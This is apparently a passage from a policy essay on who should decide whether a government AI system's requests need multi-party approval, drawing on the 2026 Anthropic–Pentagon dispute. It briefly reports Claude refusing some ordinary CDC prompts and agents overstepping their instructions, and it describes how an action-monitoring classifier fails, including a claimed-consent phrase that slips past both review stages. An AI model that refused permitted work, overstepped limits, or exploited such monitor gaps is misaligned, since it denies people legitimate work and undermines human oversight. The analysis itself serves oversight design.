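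Emergency powers can also become routine. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. American law ends such an emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents were still renewing this one more than 45 years later. An end date is a weak limit when the person who holds the power can also extend it, so the draft leaves extensions to the approvers.

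A heavy workload would make it harder for the approvers to control abuse. If each of the forty agencies declared one emergency a day, the reviews would fill the panel's whole day, and the approvers would have a strong incentive to approve them without proper scrutiny. The rule should therefore limit repeated declarations. After three emergencies of the same kind in 90 days, the agency would have to apply for a standing authorisation, because it could foresee the fourth. After two refusals, it would lose the emergency power until five approvers voted to restore it. Until then, another agency's duty officer would decide its urgent cases.

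## Who decides whether a request needs approval?

The classification decision is whether a given request meets a trigger. Suppose a minister in the invented government makes that decision for his own requests. He could avoid every vote by concluding, each time, that his request was not the kind that needs votes from five of the seven approvers. He would not have to remove any approvers, override their votes, or break the rule.

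Real governments have done something similar by how they interpreted single words. American presidents avoided the War Powers Resolution's time limit by how they interpreted "hostilities", and the FBI had a filter it could use to reach Americans' messages without the search counting as a "query". In 2026, the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought publicly over who should decide what a military may do with an AI model.

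### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

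In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

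The department would still have to obey the law under such a clause, but its own lawyers would normally decide what the law allowed. The supplier would have no separate list of forbidden uses to hold the department to.

In practice, the department would have made most of these decisions under Anthropic's terms too. The limits were purely contractual, and would have mattered mainly if a breach came to light. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model the department was already running. If an analyst had wanted to search the records of 12,000 Americans, somebody in the department would have decided whether that was "mass" surveillance.

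Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, accused Anthropic of wanting much more. He wrote that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. That would have been per-action consent with a company as the approver. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restrictions beyond its usage policies.

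OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after the government broke with Anthropic. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. These limits mostly repeat duties the department already had, and "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that an agency calls incidental. Amodei reportedly told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater", but his company competes with OpenAI.

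### What the government did and what the courts ruled

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

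He used two procurement laws, so the dispute went to two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, denied it a fair process and misused the first law. She did not rule on who should set the limits. In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, in March, she had called that a public policy question not for the court to answer, and had noted that everyone agreed the department could choose another supplier.

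The second designation rests on a separate statute, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) explains. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority wrote that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

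The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but this ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

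An impatient department could use the majority's reasoning against multi-party approval. A system that pauses until five people consent also has a built-in restriction, which the department could call a risk. A law that requires approval should define the pause as part of what the government is buying.

### Should a supplier decide?

The government's main argument is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, objects to a company "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". It also argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of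 ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

Anthropic bases its case on knowledge of its own product. Amodei told the department that the company based the limits on its understanding of how its models fail. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

Forethought thinks contracts should let both companies and governments veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. But in its later policy list, Forethought concedes that companies are badly placed to police what governments do, partly because contracts often forbid the companies to keep any data.

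The accountability argument is strong against a company that wants to rule on each request during a war, but much weaker against a few limits written into a contract before the sale, since the government can read them and buy elsewhere. Because the government can buy elsewhere, a supplier's limits are also a poor safeguard for the public. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns.

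A supplier is therefore a poor choice to classify daily requests, and a national AGI project that built its own system wouldn't have one.

### Five possible deciders

| Decider | Independence | Speed | Expertise | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requester | None | Seconds | Knows the task, perhaps not the rule | Whatever the task needs |
| The project's lawyers | Low | Hours or days | Know the rule, less about the technology | Usually full |
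| The AI system | Depends on who trains it | Under a second | Broad, but unreliable in odd cases | Everything it is connected to |
| An independent office or court | High, if the government can't dismiss its members | Hours to weeks | Grows with experience | Needs clearance, and agencies may hold things back |
| Any single approver | Depends on who chose her | Minutes, once she hears of the request | Varies | Only what the log shows her |

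Suppose the head of the invented government has lost an election and must leave office in six weeks. The interior ministry asks the system to "draft plans to keep order during the transfer of power". This could mean preparing for large crowds and rival marches, as any responsible government would, or it could mean sealing off parliament and detaining the winner's supporters.

The earlier drafts don't settle the matter. The rule on force covers orders but not plans, so the request would need approval only under the effects clause, if a reasonable official would expect the plan to weaken the power of courts, legislators or voters to check the government.

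The **requester** knows best what the plan is for and would say within seconds that it was for crowd control. But a plotter would say the same, and even an honest official might overlook the effects clause because he would be thinking about barriers and ambulances.

The **project's lawyers** would take a day and probably conclude that a plan is not an order, so the request needs no approval. That is a fair reading of the rule on force, but they might look no further. They work for a project whose head may owe his job to the outgoing government, and lawyers with an impatient client tend to look for a reading that lets him proceed. They would be more careful if they had to send their written opinion to the approvers.

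The AI system could compare the request with all the ministry's other requests. If someone there had asked for a list of police commanders who once refused an order, the system could connect the two requests. As in the draft rule on surveillance, it could also write the plan, check it, and withhold it if it would close parliament.

But a system can misjudge a request if it doesn't know enough about the person asking. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix this, and found no sign of malice. An official with an urgent task would still have had to wait for the fix.

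### How should the system read an unclear rule?

Forethought considers three ways for an AI system to handle cases where a rule is unclear, and finds a danger in each.

The system could follow the **author's intent**, inferring what the person who wrote the rule meant. Forethought objects that this gives authors far too much power, because they may have meant something that no other reader could find in the text. If the drafter of the effects clause privately thought that "voters" meant the government's own supporters, the system might let the ministry lock out everyone else.

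The system could follow a **committee** by predicting how an appointed group would interpret the rule. Courts already interpret laws in this way. However, a committee that every powerful system obeyed could itself seize power. If a supreme court today baselessly claimed the right to govern, the army would probably ignore it, but systems trained to defer to the court would not. Forethought suggests having the system predict what the members would say if they were in their right minds and acting in good faith, though it admits that this is less well defined.

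Or the system could **interpret the text** for itself. Somebody could then find an unanticipated loophole, such as calling an order a "plan". Developers could train the system to reject unreasonable loopholes, but it would soon face hard judgements about which ones are unreasonable.

Forethought doesn't choose among these. Its firmest advice is to put a great deal of effort and computing power into finding difficult cases in advance, including absurd ones, and to test both the rules and the models on them. For the transfer of power, testers could write several hundred versions of the ministry's request. In some, the head of government has won the election. In others, two people claim to have won, and a few include an absurd detail, such as a plan to use parliament as a police canteen.

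The committee is less dangerous if its power is limited. If it can only decide which requests need a vote, a corrupt committee could block a great deal of useful work but couldn't send troops. It could still do harm by exempting dangerous requests from a vote, so somebody else must be able to challenge those exemptions.

### A system that follows the law

"Law-following AI" is a proposal to train government AI systems to obey the law as well as instructions. The system, as well as the department's lawyers, would then interpret what "lawful" means in "all lawful uses". In its policy list, Forethought supports the idea but notes several open questions, including which laws a system must follow, in what settings, and how it should decide whether an action is likely to break one.

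The last question is difficult because legality is often a matter of probability before a court has ruled. If the system refused only actions it thought were more likely than not to be illegal, then given ten actions that each had a 40% chance of being illegal, it would carry out all of them, and about four would be illegal. If it refused whenever the chance was above 5%, it might refuse a large share of ordinary police work. One compromise would be to refuse when the chance is above 90%, proceed when it is below 10%, and send everything in between to people. These thresholds are illustrative. An overconfident system would send people too few cases.

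The facts can be uncertain too. If two candidates both claim to have won, the legality of the ministry's plan may depend on which of them is right. A system that accepted the ministry's account would be taking sides. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how a system should interpret the law when people make contradictory claims.

Forethought also mentions a more modest requirement, that government systems not help undermine the constitutional order. This is closer to what the approvers care about, but just as hard to assess. Under either requirement, someone still has to decide whether a request needs approval, since a lawful request can still need five votes.

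### An office, a court or one approver

An independent office could ask the ministry who wanted the plan, what it would cover and who would receive it. The office might then divide the request, so that planning for traffic, ambulances and ordinary crowd control would need no vote, while anything that restricted access to parliament, involved election officials or prepared for mass arrests would need five votes. This is better than approving or refusing the whole request, and the requester would have had little reason to suggest it.

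The office could be small, because it could settle most doubtful requests in a few minutes each by checking the list. Its weakness is that it depends on what agencies tell it. A court would usually be more independent but slower, so it would suit appeals better than daily decisions.

A **single approver** could also have the right to force a vote on a request, even if everyone else thought it needed no approval. The US Supreme Court has a milder version of this rule. Four of its nine justices can make the court hear a case, although deciding it takes a majority. An approver chosen by the opposition would surely force a vote on the ministry's request if she knew about it. She would therefore need a searchable log, and the system would have to alert her to sensitive requests before it answered.

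She could also use the right to obstruct the government. Without a cap, one determined approver could call in enough cases to fill the panel's whole week. If each of the seven approvers could call in at most ten cases a week, the panel would have up to seventy extra votes to hold. A panel that decides forty cases a day has time for 200 in a five-day week, so called-in cases could take up about a third of its time, which seems acceptable.

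The five deciders work better together than alone. The requester can supply the facts, the lawyers can give a written opinion, and the system can screen every request. The office can classify doubtful requests, and any approver can challenge the office's classification.

### When the classification is disputed

When people disagree about whether a request needs approval, the system should wait by default. Waiting may delay a harmless plan, but if the system proceeds until somebody proves that approval is needed, the ministry will have its plan before the argument ends. The emergency clause can cover requests that cannot wait.

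The requester should also bear the burden of proof. He knows why he wants the plan, while an approver who suspects a hidden purpose usually has no way to prove it. For the invented government, the rule might read:

If the system is unsure whether a trigger applies to a request, it must hold the request while an independent office decides, within 24 hours, whether one does. The requester must show that no trigger applies. If he fails to, or if the office misses the deadline, the request needs votes from five of the seven approvers. The system must also hold any request that an approver calls in, and these requests always need five votes. Each approver may call in up to ten requests a week. The government may not dismiss the office's members or instruct them. A decision that a request needs no approval applies only to that request. The office must publish its reasons within 30 days. It may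 leave out secret facts, but it must explain how it interpreted the rule.

If the office misses its deadline, the request goes to a vote, because a government could otherwise win every dispute by understaffing the office. Each decision covers only one request, so a generous decision can't become a standing authorisation. If the office decided that a plan for this year's crowds needed no approval, the ministry could not reuse that decision for a different plan after the next election.

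Publishing past classifications helps honest officials predict what will need approval and lets outsiders object when the meaning of a word starts to shift. Like a published list of uses, it could also help officials evade the rule, but less so if the system checks both the request and the plan it writes. For secret work, the office could publish a sentence such as "A plan that restricts access to parliament needs approval even if it contains no orders," which wouldn't reveal where the police intended to stand.

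The office will never see requests that the system wrongly treats as clearly needing no approval, so auditors also need to check some of the requests that went ahead without it. Forethought wants American agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and treat them as federal records. Auditors could then draw a random sample of these requests from the logs. If one in a thousand should have gone to a vote, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

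A random sample is much worse at finding a particular dangerous request. If the ministry's plan were among a million requests that day, a sample of 3,000 would have a 0.3% chance of including it. Auditors should therefore check a larger share of requests where a mistake would matter most. In the weeks before a transfer of power, perhaps 2,000 requests a day would concern the police, the army, parliament or the election. If auditors read 500 of those at random, they would have a 25% chance of finding the plan. Even then, they might find it only after the ministry had received it.

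## Is it worse to require approval too often or too rarely?

An office that sorts requests will sometimes send a harmless one to the approvers and sometimes let a dangerous one through. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. If the office held every request that mentioned the police, it would catch an interior ministry plan to seal off parliament, but it would also hold every order for police uniforms.

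### What each mistake costs

Requiring approval too often causes delay. A forecast of hospital admissions that is held a day for a vote may arrive after the hospital has run out of beds. Approvers who see mostly harmless cases may also start to read requests carelessly, as doctors do with drug warnings.

Officials who must seek approval too often may take their work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent began a quarter of interactive sessions with approval requests switched off. An official facing a day's wait could paste a list of residents into a commercial chatbot on his own phone, where the approvers could neither vote on the request nor see a log of it.

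Governments also worry about falling behind rivals. In May 2026 President Trump pulled a draft order on voluntary government review of powerful AI models before their release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China. The order he signed in June cut the review from 90 days to 30. His former adviser David Sacks welcomed the cut because "in the AI race, every day counts," according to *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026). Forethought accepts that rules on government AI may slow its adoption, and prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly, because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

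If a rule requires approval too rarely, the dangerous act goes ahead and may look properly supervised. A minister whose requests never went to the approvers could truthfully tell parliament that seven approvers oversee the system and have never objected to anything he asked for. Officials who might have refused to help could assume that somebody had already checked. A narrow rule can therefore be worse than none if it leads people to stop watching.

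### Ten requests in a million

Suppose ten of the invented government's million daily requests need approval, and a classifier (software that sorts the requests) catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught | 9 | 9 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of flagged requests that need approval | 0.9% | 8.3% |
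| Panels needed, at 40 cases a day each | 26 | 3 |

The classifier correctly clears 99.9% of harmless requests, but harmless requests are so much more common that it still sends the approvers 111 of them for every dangerous one. Catching all ten dangerous requests would barely change the approvers' workload, but lowering the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would cut it by almost 90%.

Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that checks each of an agent's actions with a fast filter, then reasons more carefully about the ones the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. At that rate, the invented government would have 4,000 false alarms a day. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous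 actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions.

A second stage removes false alarms only where it doesn't repeat the first stage's mistakes. If it independently clears 90% of harmless requests, it cuts 1,000 false alarms to 100, but if it misreads the same requests in the same way, all 1,000 remain. Anthropic's two stages read the same text, yet the second still removed about 95% of the false alarms, so a second stage can help even when its errors aren't completely independent of the first's. Relying on the same text is still a weakness. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. An official who wrote "the minister has agreed" might get past both stages.

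A second stage of review that sees only flagged requests can't catch dangerous ones that the first stage missed. Somebody would have to check the unflagged requests too, and even that works badly if both reviewers have the same blind spots. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, without telling them what it was measuring, replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while software checking the same commands blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers caught six of the 116 that the software missed, but would have caught about sixteen if the two sets of errors had been unrelated. Adding the testers to the software would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

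Anthropic sells the software, and the testers were not protecting their own projects, so a formal panel should do better than the testers did. But a second reviewer in the invented government should have information that the classifier lacks, perhaps from phoning the official who made the request.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple rule is to require approval when:

probability of serious harm × harm that approval would prevent > cost of review

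Suppose a vote costs £500, including the approvers' time and the delay. With 1,000 false alarms a day, 0.9% of flagged requests are dangerous, so voting on them is worthwhile if it prevents more than about £56,000 of harm per dangerous request. With 100 false alarms a day, that threshold falls to about £6,000. If the approvers voted on all million requests, the threshold would be £50 million.

Requiring approval more often can prevent less harm if it overworks the approvers. Suppose a broad trigger sends them 1,009 requests a day, nine of them dangerous, and they stop only half of the dangerous ones, which is four or five. A narrower trigger might send them only eight dangerous requests, but with 100 false alarms. If they then stopped nine in ten of the dangerous requests, they would stop about seven.

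Irreversible harm justifies more false alarms because nobody can repair it later. Suppose two requests each have a one in 1,000 chance of doing £10 million of harm, and a vote costs about £500. The first request is a batch of benefit payments. If it goes wrong, auditors will recover all but £100,000, so a vote beforehand would save only £100 on average, and the project should log the request and check it afterwards instead. The second request would send model weights abroad, where nobody could get them back, so a vote would save £10,000 on average. The approvers could review about 20,000 transfers to stop one bad one before the votes cost more than they saved, but only 200 batches of payments.

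Delay can be irreversible too, if a patient dies while the approvers are reading, so the cost of review has to include that risk.

The rule fails when nobody knows the probabilities. No government has records from enough AGI systems to estimate how often a request leads to a coup. If the harm would be £1 billion, an approver who puts the chance at one in 1,000 should pay up to £1 million for a review, while one who puts it at one in ten million should pay up to £100. People also disagree about what a free election is worth in pounds, and anyone can justify reviewing any request by imagining a large enough disaster.

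A government can still use the rule where it has experience, such as with payment errors. For a few extreme and irreversible acts, it should require approval without estimating the odds each time.

### Too many secrets

Government secrecy in the United States shows how a restriction can spread when the people who apply it suffer little of the harm it causes. Officials classify a document, or mark it secret, because its release could damage national security. According to *Modernizing the Government's Classification System* (Goitein, 2023), a Defense Department committee warned in 1956 that excessive secrecy had reached "serious proportions", and later government studies agreed. The Navy kept a report on shark attacks secret until a congressional subcommittee asked about it in 1958, although newspapers had already covered some of the attacks.

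Nobody knows how much government secrecy is unnecessary. An official who served under President Reagan thought 90% of it was, while one who served under George W. Bush put the figure at 50%. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) shows that an appeals panel reviewed 33 documents that year and released 26 of them wholly or partly. But these documents may not be typical, because people appeal over documents they expect to be harmless, and some of these were decades old. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that when government employees challenged hundreds of secrecy markings in an earlier year, they won only 8% of the cases.

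Goitein blames overclassification on wide discretion and one-sided incentives. Officials who fail to protect something sensitive face harsh penalties, but none has faced serious consequences for classifying too much. Classifying everything is also quicker than thinking about each document, and it can hide mistakes or keep a rival agency out.

Classifying too much can harm security as well as openness. The 9/11 Commission found that it had made it harder for agencies to share what they knew before the attacks. The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification*, part of a bipartisan 1997 report, concluded that too much secrecy had weakened the protection of the country's core secrets. The Center for Effective Government's *Could Secrecy Caps Reduce Over-Classification?* quotes Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote in 1971 that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified",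 because careless people ignore the system and others use it to protect themselves.

Classification reform has been slow partly because presidents set most of the rules by executive order. The Moynihan Commission wanted Congress to put them in a statute, but little came of this, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The government also doesn't know how large the problem is. It counted about 49 million decisions in 2017 to classify material because it repeated existing secrets, but the data were so poor that it has published no total since. The appeals panel decided fourteen cases in fiscal 2024 and had about 1,200 waiting. The Public Interest Declassification Board complains in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that some of the 9/11 Commission's own records are still secret, against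 the commission's wishes.

The office that decides which requests need approval would have similar incentives. People would blame it for missing a plot, but few would notice a thousand delayed requests. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Study Shows Needless Secrecy Harms National Security, Corrodes Democracy* recommends that officials give short written reasons for each secrecy decision and undergo spot audits. Auditors could check the office in the same way and publish its false alarms as well as its misses. The office would also meet more resistance than secrecy does, because officials would have to wait for the approval votes they need.

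### A short list or a broad one?

A short, firm list might cover only a few acts, such as putting a changed model into use, moving its weights, attacking people, and identifying people by their political activity. Every official could memorise it, and the approvers could study each case. Few people would need to evade it to get ordinary work done, so a leader would have little excuse to abolish it. A breach would also be obvious. If a leader sent armed drones into the capital without a vote, soldiers and judges would know at once that he had broken the law, whereas they might argue for weeks about how to interpret a clause in a longer list.

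Supporters of a broad list with light review can reply that a plotter would read the short list too. He would use the system freely for duty rosters, road closures and rankings of officials, and leave the listed acts until he no longer needed anyone's consent. Under light review, a reviewer could notice these preparations early. If one trained reviewer can check a request for £5 instead of £500, and the check prevents as much harm, it is worthwhile even when harm is a hundredth as likely. The reviewer would only have to ask a question or pass the request on, not prove that there was a plot.

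The answer depends heavily on whether light review catches anything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. They may often have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. Software can review small requests more consistently than people can, but whoever controls it could set it to ignore some of them.

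The hypothetical government should therefore require a vote only for a short list of uses. It should apply light review to a broader list, but only to refer suspicious requests to the office. Passing light review should never count as multi-party approval.

### Testing the list on invented cases

A government could test a draft list before adopting it. Forethought calls setting limits for government AI "a tough line-drawing exercise", because the limits have to be meaningful without making models refuse too often.

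To test a draft list of uses that require approval, people who had no part in drafting it would write several thousand requests, many in pairs that differ by one fact. One request might be for road closures for a marathon, and the other for the same closures on the day parliament votes on removing the president. A group from several parties would decide, without seeing the list, which requests should need approval. If its members often disagreed, the drafters would have to settle the list's purpose before improving its wording. The drafters would then apply the list to the requests and count how often it required approval unnecessarily and how often it failed to require approval that was needed.

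The test needs invented dangerous requests because real ones are rare. With a thousand invented requests, it would measure a 90% catch rate to within about two percentage points. False alarms are easier to study with real requests, but measuring their rate takes many more requests. Even if 10,000 harmless requests raised no alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.03%, or 300 false alarms a day. The government could run the trigger for a month without holding any requests and record which ones it would have held.

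The drafters should not see all the cases, or they may write a list that works only for those cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's checking software and shared the attacks that worked. After Anthropic improved the software, Apollo tested it with attacks it had kept back. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

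Good results on invented cases may not carry over to real ones. Anthropic's software missed 5.7% of invented attempts to steal data but 17% of the real cases in which the agent had overstepped, although the two sets of cases involved different kinds of actions.

Outsiders can't run such tests if the trigger is secret. Trump's June 2026 order calls for a classified test of which AI models are powerful enough for review. Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that researchers and journalists won't know how consistently officials apply it. For an approval rule, the government could publish the list and the results and keep only the held-back cases secret.

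### Changing the list

Any list goes out of date. In 2008, 67% of the guides that tell American officials what to classify had gone five years without an update, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program*.

The earlier hybrid rule let four of the seven approvers add a use but required five to remove one, so the list would tend to grow. Making every entry expire would be dangerous, though, because a leader could remove one just by preventing the vote to renew it. A better clause would treat the original entries and later additions differently:

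The original entries on the list never expire. Four of the seven approvers may add an entry, which lapses after two years unless four vote to keep it. Removing an original entry requires five votes, including one from an approver chosen by the opposition, and the removal takes effect only after the next general election. Any waiver, exemption or new definition that narrows an entry counts as a removal. The head of government may propose changes but may not vote on them, suspend an entry or dismiss an approver. Each year, auditors must test the list on new cases and publish the misses, false alarms and delays for every entry.

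A leader who removed an original entry would have to face the voters before benefiting from its removal. But a badly written entry might cause trouble for years. The approvers could reduce this with a standing authorisation for the harmless requests it catches.

American nuclear secrecy has a similar safeguard. According to the Moynihan Commission, the Department of Energy needs the Defense Department's approval before moving information about the military use of nuclear weapons out of a specially protected category. But both departments answer to the president, and other secrets have less protection. In July 2026, Trump said that Bill Pulte, his acting director of national intelligence, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*).

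A leader whose party controlled the legislature could still repeal the clause if it were in an ordinary statute. A country could make repeal harder by putting the clause in its constitution. Sweden, for example, normally changes its constitution only if parliament votes for the same text twice, with a general election in between. Such a rule would not stop a leader popular enough to win both votes.
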